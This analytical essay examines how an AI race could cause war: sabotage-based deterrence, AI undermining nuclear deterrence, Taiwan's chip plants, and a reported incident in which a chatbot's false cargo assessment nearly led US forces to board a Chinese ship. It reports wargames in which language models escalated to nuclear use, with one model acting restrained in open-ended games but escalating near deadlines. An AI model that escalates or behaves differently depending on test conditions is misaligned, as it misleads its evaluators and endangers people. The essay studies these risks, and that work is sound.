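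In terms of the worked case, covert sabotage makes c very small. The threat to carry it out is believable because the state would lose little by doing so, but for the same reason sabotage can be worth trying even against a programme that poses only a modest danger. Karl Mueller of RAND makes a similar point in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that a state that loses little by attacking has little reason to hold back, even if the chance of success is tiny.

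### Whether the threat would work

Critics responded quickly. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. By December, there was a literature on the proposal, which *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) reviewed.

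Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a determined state. If they didn't, the next step would be to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that looks harmless, and they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues have also written an article on six ways AI could cause a major war "and Why It Probably Won't". Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states develop better cyberattacks so that they never have to choose between bombing and giving up.

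The doubt is weaker if the danger becomes obvious. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that an attacker might hope to keep a limited strike from escalating, especially if it used only conventional or cyber weapons.

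A state could also try to protect its project by burying its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that this would be impractical. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and engineers would struggle to cool the machines or add more later. Rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built, and hackers and disloyal staff would remain a danger afterwards.

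As alternatives to burying facilities, Mueller discusses spreading AI work over many sites, keeping spare capacity, and sharing the load with allies. He thinks physically crippling the large American AI industry would take much more than a few low-casualty strikes. A bigger attack is more likely to bring a nuclear response, so dispersal could make an attacker hesitate even if every building were easy to hit. Dispersal would help less against hackers, who can look for the weakest site.

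MAIM also works only if states know which projects to attack, because a state that discovers a secret project after it is finished can no longer deter it. Here too, military computing is hard to tell from civilian. In the same volume, Miles Brundage adds that a company may run a data centre in another country, and that better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI partly because nobody could verify it, yet their own scheme would be far safer with verification. They would reply that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to admit inspectors. Brundage thinks that special hardware and a record of how each large cluster is used could eventually make such inspections work, but earlier arms control agreements took years to negotiate.

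Another objection is that one side may have less to lose than the other. Mueller, citing a commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for a queen. If the trailing state wrecks the leader's AI programme and loses its own in retaliation, it still comes out ahead. To deter it, the leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, and such threats are less believable and more dangerous. Mutual assured destruction did not have this weakness, because each side stood to lose nearly everything.

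This is only a partial objection to MAIM, since it suggests that a lagging state's threat to sabotage the leader is quite believable. But the same state may also sabotage a leader that isn't trying to dominate anyone, and MAIM offers little to deter it.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but the attacks they recommend most leave few signs. A team whose model has been sabotaged may blame its own engineers and try again. Mueller adds that the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, although attacks that are easy to hide may also do less damage.

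Finally, states may not think as MAIM requires. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can and put the technology to better use. China might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes an attack less likely but leaves them less careful about their own systems. A state that already had AGI might also attack others to keep its lead.

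Espionage and quiet sabotage seem likely in any serious race, whatever governments think of MAIM. Physical attacks between nuclear powers are much less likely, and threats of them are less credible. If that is right, MAIM would probably slow a determined programme rather than stop it. A country could recover from successful sabotage far more easily than from a war, because its population and most of its industry would be unharmed. But the rivalry would continue, and both governments would face the same choice again once the victim had rebuilt.

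Governments can make an attack less attractive in other ways, which Mueller groups into protecting the programme, threatening to punish an attacker, and reassuring rivals that they have nothing to fear. Some of these conflict. For example, a state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure a rival cannot also defend them well. Leaving them exposed would also be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own much of the industry. Better tools for tracing cyberattacks avoid this conflict because they threaten only attackers.

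Brundage would tie any threat of force to clear safety and security rules, and use it only in extreme cases, after measures such as cutting off chips. A country would then know what it had to do to avoid an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to guess how alarmed its rivals are.

### Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The worked case assumed that a rival's AI could cut a state's chance of winning to 0.05. That is a strong assumption if the state has nuclear weapons. Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argued in the Perry World House volume that even superintelligence would probably not give anyone an advantage that large.

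A nuclear state can protect itself from invasion by being able to destroy some of the invader's cities, even if it could not defeat the invader's army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to overthrow North Korea's government or make it disarm. Fearon compares earlier wars to wrestling matches and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept. A richer or better-armed country can still lose such a conflict if it cares less about what is at stake.

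To escape this, a state with advanced AI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used, or intercept nearly all of them before they reached their targets.

The first approach requires finding and destroying submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. If a rival has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all eight is only about 66 per cent. Even if AI raises the chance for each submarine to 99 per cent, the attacker still has about an 8 per cent chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine may be able to destroy several cities.

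A leader reckless enough to be tempted by an 8 per cent risk would still have to believe the 99 per cent figure, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining so much information from different sensors may be an impossible computing problem, which the defender can make harder with decoys.

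A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system instead. Fearon thinks the effect would usually be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by bombing the rival or overthrowing its government. The defender could also isolate its nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and use printed tables of random codes.

Missile defence looks even less promising to him. The defender would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and fly among decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country, as drugs already are. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could hide them in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

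Others are less confident. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make submarines visible, find mobile missile launchers, produce a working missile shield or lead to weapons that nobody has thought of. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might overcome cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) contradicts Fearon's view in its title, and starts from the premise that military planners have long considered nuclear attacks meant to cripple an opponent's arsenal, despite the logic of mutual destruction.

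Rendall and colleagues write that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can define an intelligence that nobody can conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Fearon answers at least part of this well, arguing that if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows, racing to build it makes no sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with it. But he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons.

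Fearon's countermeasures would take years to build, test and put into service, and a state with an intelligence explosion under way might not give its rivals that long. But that state would also need time to manufacture sensors, missiles and drones, and to train forces to use them, before its plans became a real threat. On balance, Fearon's case is convincing for a well-prepared nuclear state that sees the danger early, but weaker for one that has a small arsenal or notices too late.

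If Fearon is right, the fall in the declining state's chances is much smaller than 0.45. A fall of 0.1, for example, would not justify a war with combined costs of 0.2, even if nuclear retaliation were impossible. He therefore sees little reason for either an all-out AI race or an attack to prevent one. But as Mueller says, decision-makers' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI really is. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent will soon be useless has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

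A smaller improvement could also be dangerous if AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but still not safe. Fearon doubts that leaders would launch one in cold blood, but in a serious crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He argued in a 1995 article that no peaceful bargain is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism produces both this danger and preventive war. States could respond to the fear of a first strike with more weapons, or with launch procedures that leave less time to think.

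An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues against treating the race to AGI as a contest to rule the world, whether or not AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines it, everybody is in danger whoever wins. The second possibility is more troubling because the danger would begin before anyone had won.

### Taiwan's chip plants

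Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Fearon's work on commitment helps to explain why states may fight over territory that is a source of military power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the new position to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Control of Taiwan's chip plants could likewise affect who wins an AI race, so a concession over the island might weaken the United States in every later dispute. Fearon finds that this kind of war requires a transfer that changes military strength in one large jump. States can avoid it if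 they can divide the territory and trade it in small pieces, but a few highly specialised plants would be hard to divide.

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI programme might also attack Taiwan's chip plants. This would hurt American AI companies without hitting American soil, so the attacker might expect a weaker response than if it bombed data centres in Texas. The effect would be slow, because chips already in data centres would keep working. The attack could hold back a programme that needed several more generations of chips, but it would do little to stop one months from success. It would also hurt any attacker that still depended on Taiwanese chips, directly or through smuggling.

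A war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI could still spread to AI programmes. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to gain leverage or weaken its economy. Better military AI could also affect whether such a war starts. Fearon worries that improved targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. But over the longer run he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

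Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States build more advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off its supply. An attacker would then gain less by destroying the Taiwanese plants. But Brundage warns that if the United States and China develop separate supply chains, they may depend on each other less and have less reason to negotiate. Inspectors would also find it harder to track the world's chips, which is the main proposed way to verify limits on AI.

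## How AI in command and intelligence could start or widen a war by mistake

A war could start with a deliberate strike on a rival's data centres to stop its AI programme, or by mistake, because a military acted on false information. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. Neither government has confirmed the story. If the report is right, AI can lead to a serious military mistake without superintelligence or autonomous weapons.

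### From sensor to decision

Sensors and spies detect something, analysts assess what it is, staff recommend a response, a commander gives an order, and forces carry it out. AI can speed up each step, but it can also introduce errors at each one.

Detection is hard because real threats are rare. Suppose a navy screens 1,000 cargoes a month, one of which contains weapons parts. Its AI tool nearly always spots such parts but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent cargoes, so analysts get about ten false alarms and one real one. If the tool is fast enough to screen 100,000 cargoes a month, and the extra ones are all innocent, analysts have to check about 1,000 false alarms and still get only one real one, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

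Militaries now use language models to help assess intelligence. In 2024, American Marines on ships in the Pacific used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence for the first time, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. Analysts who use these tools may stop checking the results. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research that found that users of language models spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on them even when they know they are wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users gives them false confidence. Neither result comes from intelligence analysts at work, who have training that ordinary users lack. But an agreeable chatbot could still mislead an analyst who already suspects a ship.

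In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, software that helped to recommend targets produced hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, about one every minute and a half, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. In late February a missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Many people blamed AI at first, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: others missed an analyst's note, and computer systems did not share data. AI may therefore not have chosen the school, but it helped to set a pace that gave people less time to notice mistakes.

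Commanders are supposed to catch such errors before they give an order. Analysts quoted in Futurism's *Moral Hazard* warn that commanders may become too willing to defer to the algorithm. Extra layers of review help only if the reviewers work independently. If three officers each have an 80 per cent chance of spotting a false report, and each goes back to the original evidence, 0.8 per cent of false reports get past all three. If the second and third officers just read what the first approved, close to 20 per cent could get through.

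People have the least time to reconsider at the execution stage, when weapons are fired. Dozens of countries have ships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also mention a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control. If an automatic gun fires at an airliner or a rival's patrol plane by mistake, it may start a crisis before any officer has looked at the evidence.

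### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets have repeated their account.

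A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate.

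Four sources told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

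All four sources are anonymous, and the later articles mostly retell CNN's, so they are not independent confirmation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not answer CNN. An official later spoke to The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* but neither confirmed nor denied the incident, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans and remains committed to the "rigorous verification" of intelligence. Beijing had not commented when Infobae published *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) on the day of CNN's report.

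The retellings also disagree about who combined the secret and public sources. Most say that the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed it a mixture of both. If the chatbot could search secret files and build its own case, other analysts who asked about the same ship might have got the same false answer and taken it as confirmation. If the analyst chose the material, that choice may have been partly at fault.

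How reassuring this is also depends on why officials looked again. If they did so because of a routine check that stops every such report before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though rather late. It would be much less reassuring if an officer just happened to be suspicious, since the next one might not be.

Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but the error, once caught, was merely a misuse of resources. The second view is closer to the truth. For a boarding to become a nuclear war, China would have had to respond with force, the United States to retaliate, and both to keep escalating. Still, Beijing might have known that the accusation was false and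 taken the boarding for a deliberate provocation on an invented pretext, while the Americans would have read China's anger as a sign that they had found something.

One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for checking the results, and that analysts are under pressure to produce reports faster. The Pentagon's January strategy, as quoted by Hindustan Times, aims to give all three million of its military and civilian staff access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". But AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported in May that some top officers had reservations.

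Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations of the ship incident and the Iranian school strike. In their letter, reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they write that no intelligence sent to the forces should contain AI-generated errors, particularly when it could lead to action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No human or automated system could fully meet that standard. It would be easier to label AI-generated conclusions clearly and link them to the raw evidence behind them. Once the second use of AI had made the chatbot's guess look like an ordinary report, a reader had little reason to treat it differently from a finding that several people had checked.

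Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, drew a similar lesson in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. He recommends the old practice of comparing several sources. This works less well if a model has already merged the sources into one answer, because the reader cannot tell whether three reports support a claim or only one.

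### Six routes to nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons alone could soon kill a million people, the figure they use for a global catastrophe. There are too few drones for that, and states already have more destructive weapons. They are much more worried about AI in, around or against nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, communication links and procedures used to order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. They describe six ways such AI could make nuclear war more likely.

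The most obvious way AI could start or widen a war by mistake is by making nuclear decisions. An AI system might authorise a launch itself, or choose targets without human review after a person has ordered the launch. The Soviet Union came close to automating the launch decision with Perimeter, the "dead hand" system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators involved. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior US defence officials have rejected the idea, and Maas and colleagues find few states seriously interested. A shortage of training data is also an obstacle, because machine learning needs many reliable examples and good images of a rival's mobile missile launchers are scarce.

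The second route is the pressure that faster warfare puts on human leaders, even if machines have no authority over weapons. Leaders may rush because they overestimate the speed of a rival's AI, so a weapon that barely works, or that nobody has deployed, can still help cause a miscalculation.

A third danger comes from AI in systems that have no official nuclear role but affect whether nuclear forces work safely, such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that move warheads. If an AI tool shuts down part of a grid and a radar site loses power, officers may have to work out whether the cause is a software fault or the start of an attack. A rule that kept AI out of nuclear command would not prevent this.

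False information is the fourth route, and the ship incident shows how it could work without any enemy involved. A third country or a terrorist group could also use AI to forge evidence that one nuclear power was about to attack another. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation. Once leaders know that reports may be forged, they may distrust true ones as well. For example, a leader might dismiss a genuine message that a missile launch was an accident. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, as Defense One reported.

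The fifth route is an AI-assisted cyberattack on nuclear command. The attacker may not have meant to touch nuclear forces. China has weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attack on the computers used for its conventional missiles could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Britain has less of this problem because the command system for its nuclear submarines does not support conventional operations. Cyberattacks are also hard to trace quickly, so a state might retaliate against the wrong country.

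AI could unsettle the balance between nuclear powers. A drone might follow a rival's submarine only to watch it, but the crew cannot know that, and their government may fear a first strike that the drone's owner never planned.

The other five routes are more plausible at present than automatic launch, which gets the most attention, because they don't require any government to give up control of its weapons. Safeguards don't always help. Maas and colleagues draw on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems. An extra automatic safeguard can make such a system harder to understand and encourage its operators to trust it too much.

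### Language models in simulated crises

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to study how machines would behave in a crisis. Human experts played countries in a future Asian conflict with many autonomous weapons. Players showed resolve by giving their machines more or less freedom to act, and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was one game with invented weapons, it can show how such an accident might happen but not how likely it is.

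In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players in a wargame with language models. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country. Every turn, they picked from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

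All five models escalated at least sometimes, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and they tended to get into arms races. They rarely launched nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. No sensible military would use a model in that state, and the other four were much weaker than the models of 2026.

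Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The choices ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended. Random accidents sometimes made an action more escalatory than the model had chosen.

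At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Attacks on the scale of a general nuclear war occurred only rarely. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. No model surrendered or made a serious concession, however badly it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Euronews (2026) reported that chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons, which understates what happened in the games.

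Deadlines sharply changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It played cautiously in open-ended games and won none of them. In games with a known deadline, it escalated much further as the end approached, and it won three-quarters of them. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it restrained. This may be the most useful of Payne's findings for a military planning to test an AI adviser, because real crises often have deadlines and a short test may not.

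These games are weak evidence about what a real command system would do. In Payne's simulation, the model acts as head of state, with no one to consult and no one who can refuse its orders. In a real military, a model is more likely to summarise reports or suggest options to people who have their own information and reasons to avoid a nuclear war. The games also begin in a severe crisis, because researchers use them to study escalation. A 95 per cent rate of nuclear use in such games is therefore almost no evidence of how often a real dispute would turn nuclear.

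Models may also treat the task as fiction. They have been trained on novels, films and books of strategy in which nuclear crises usually have dramatic outcomes, and they face no consequences if a city is destroyed in a game. Small changes in wording may also affect their decisions, and 21 games among three models are too few to test many such changes. Militaries may be using different models by the time anyone publishes such a study.

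*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams, in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model and the instructions. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the simulated experts agreed with each other far too easily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

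That last result counts against using models to predict how a foreign government will react. If military staff ask a model to play the Chinese leadership, they may get much the same generic strategist's answers however they describe the people involved. This use of language models is more immediate than any role in launch decisions, and a wrong prediction could do a lot of harm.

The games test whether a model tends to escalate, but a model without that tendency can still cause a crisis. According to CNN's sources, the chatbot in the ship incident was wrong about some cargo, and people acted on the error. The chatbot had not recommended an attack.

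### Whether AI could prevent misunderstandings

People doing intelligence work also make many mistakes, and AI might prevent some of them. If The Decoder's account of the Iranian school strike is right, somebody had written the crucial note and others missed it. A system that searched every database and showed the note to the targeting staff might have saved the children's lives. Bradley worries about fakes, but he also says that faster analysis now allows missions that would have been impossible a few years ago.

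Better warning could also help leaders avoid a war or prepare for one. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. This is impressive if true, but one success does not show that the system is reliable. A buyer would want to know how many other wars it had predicted with the same certainty, and whether about a fifth of those failed to happen, but a company with secret clients has little reason to publish its false alarms.

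AI might also be calmer than frightened leaders, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a system short of superintelligence may overlook things that humans grasp intuitively. They cite Payne's earlier argument that an AI that assumed every actor was rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that a handful of American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. A good AI system might reach the same conclusion today, but its designers would have had to foresee the problem or train it on something similar.

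Much of the risk depends on how militaries use the time that AI saves. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. If analysts need 20 minutes to assess a warning, the leader has ten left to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the leader has 29, which is enough to call the other side or wait for a second sensor. But if faster weapons cut the total warning time to 11 minutes, the leader again has only ten minutes and depends on an assessment that nobody has had time to check.

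Competition makes commanders less likely to use the time AI saves for checking, because they may fear that a rival will use that time to attack. On present evidence, AI probably reduces misunderstandings in slow work such as monitoring treaties or searching old files for things people missed. The case for it is much weaker in a fast crisis, when the people who most need a second opinion have the least time to question it and an adversary has the strongest reason to feed the system false data.

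### What nuclear powers have promised

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues refer to recent assurances from several nations, which Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association collected in a July 2026 fact sheet, but doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit.

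These are political promises, and no inspectors check them. It is hard to see how inspectors could, because a rival would have to look inside a state's most secret computer systems, and the government could change the software after the inspection. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, were among the few states to vote against it.

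The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the radar analysis, intelligence reports or predictions of enemy behaviour that lead a president to that decision. A leader could keep every promise about human control and still order a launch because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles. The American promise of 2022 also covers actions that inform the decision, but a human in the loop may only pass on what a machine has produced. In the ship incident, the human in the loop was the analyst, who asked the question, accepted the answer and sent out the report.

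The promises also don't cover conventional war, where a nuclear crisis would probably start. A state can promise to keep humans in charge of its missiles while giving drones near a rival's submarines more freedom to act. A promise that covered more of the danger would set a minimum time for human review, require evidence from independent sensors, and commit each side to tell the other quickly when a machine had made a mistake. Shen Yi of Fudan University suggests something like this last commitment in Global Times, and points out that the two countries could manage such risks together without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

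A mistake is easiest to undo early. American officials could turn back their aircraft, and after a boarding they could still have apologised and released the ship, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Once each side believes the other has attacked on purpose, even proof of the original error may not end the fighting. Leaders would also need a way to stop automated forces already in action.

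## How many people such a war could kill

In a nuclear war, blast, burns and radiation would kill many people within days or weeks. Others would die over the following months because hospitals, water supplies and power grids had stopped working. Famine could kill far more people than either, even in countries that no missile had hit, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Deaths from famine are also the hardest to estimate.

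### Warheads and direct deaths

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Of these, 4,012 were deployed, and SIPRI thinks just over half of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, and together they hold about 83 per cent of the world's total (TRT World, *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*).

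The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, and militaries now class weapons of that size as "low-yield". Maas and colleagues report that American planners in 1955 expected an attack with larger weapons to kill about 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which used the whole American arsenal, would have killed 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on such plans, later recalled estimates of up to 600 million once planners included fallout over neutral and allied countries. That was about a fifth of the world's population at the time, and it excluded deaths from Soviet weapons and famine.

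### Deaths from broken infrastructure

Many survivors of the explosions would depend on systems that no longer worked. A hospital needs electricity, clean water, drugs and staff who can get to work, and each of those needs fuel, communications and money that still has value. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, describes how a local shock could spread through supply chains, financial systems and communication networks. The committee of scientists behind the review expects disease, malnutrition and mass displacement, but it did no modelling of its own and does not estimate the number of deaths.

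Peacetime disasters give a rough idea of the scale. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the first official count was 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths over the next several months, during which much of the island had no power. That is about one person in 1,100. The same rate among a billion people would mean roughly 900,000 deaths. The rate after a large nuclear war could be many times higher, because a rich country sent help to Puerto Rico and after such a war there might be nobody to send it.

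### From burning cities to failed harvests

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues warned the public about nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities. Two years later the Reagan administration said it had "very little confidence" in anyone's ability to predict the effect in numbers. The basic mechanism is simple, but every step is hard to measure.

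The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a strong column of hot air carries soot upwards. A firestorm formed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

How long the soot stays in the air depends mostly on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes much of it out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which lies above the weather, it can stay for years and spread around the world. The dark soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so it can keep rising after the fire has gone out.

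With less sunlight reaching the ground, land cools quickly. Rainfall patterns start to change within about two weeks. Oceans cool more slowly but could stay cold for decades after the soot has gone. Crops get too little warmth, light and water, and a single frost in the growing season can ruin a harvest. Damage to the ozone layer would also let more ultraviolet radiation through.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) turned this chain into estimates of deaths, in a paper in the journal *Nature Food*. They fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries for six different amounts of soot. Three of the six give the range:

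| War | Soot | Direct deaths | Fall in crop calories | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

In the other three cases, all wars between India and Pakistan with 250 weapons, famine would kill between 0.9 and 2.1 billion people. Common Dreams' *Full Scale Nuclear War Between US and Russia* (2022) reported that in the largest war, food production would reach its lowest point around four years after the attack.

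The famine figures are for the end of the second year, and they rest on strong assumptions about how people would behave: that countries stop trading food, and that within each country survivors get just enough to live on while everybody else gets nothing. Real governments could hardly ration so efficiently, and food would spoil or go to whoever had guns, so the toll would be higher. It could be lower if people changed what they grow and eat or kept some trade going.

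The totals also assume a world population of 6.7 billion, the figure for 2010, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* (2022). The worst case would therefore kill about 80 per cent of people. Axios' *5 billion could starve to death* (2022) gives a share of about two-thirds, which fits the larger population of 2022. If 80 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people died, the toll would be about 6.6 billion.

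### How much soot would rise

All of these deaths depend on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and scientists disagree widely about that. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the same sort of regional war with 100 weapons. They simulated the fire itself, using a suburb of Atlanta as the target, rather than assuming how much smoke would rise. In their model, about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, 25 times less than in the smallest case that Xia and colleagues studied, and the effect on climate was small.

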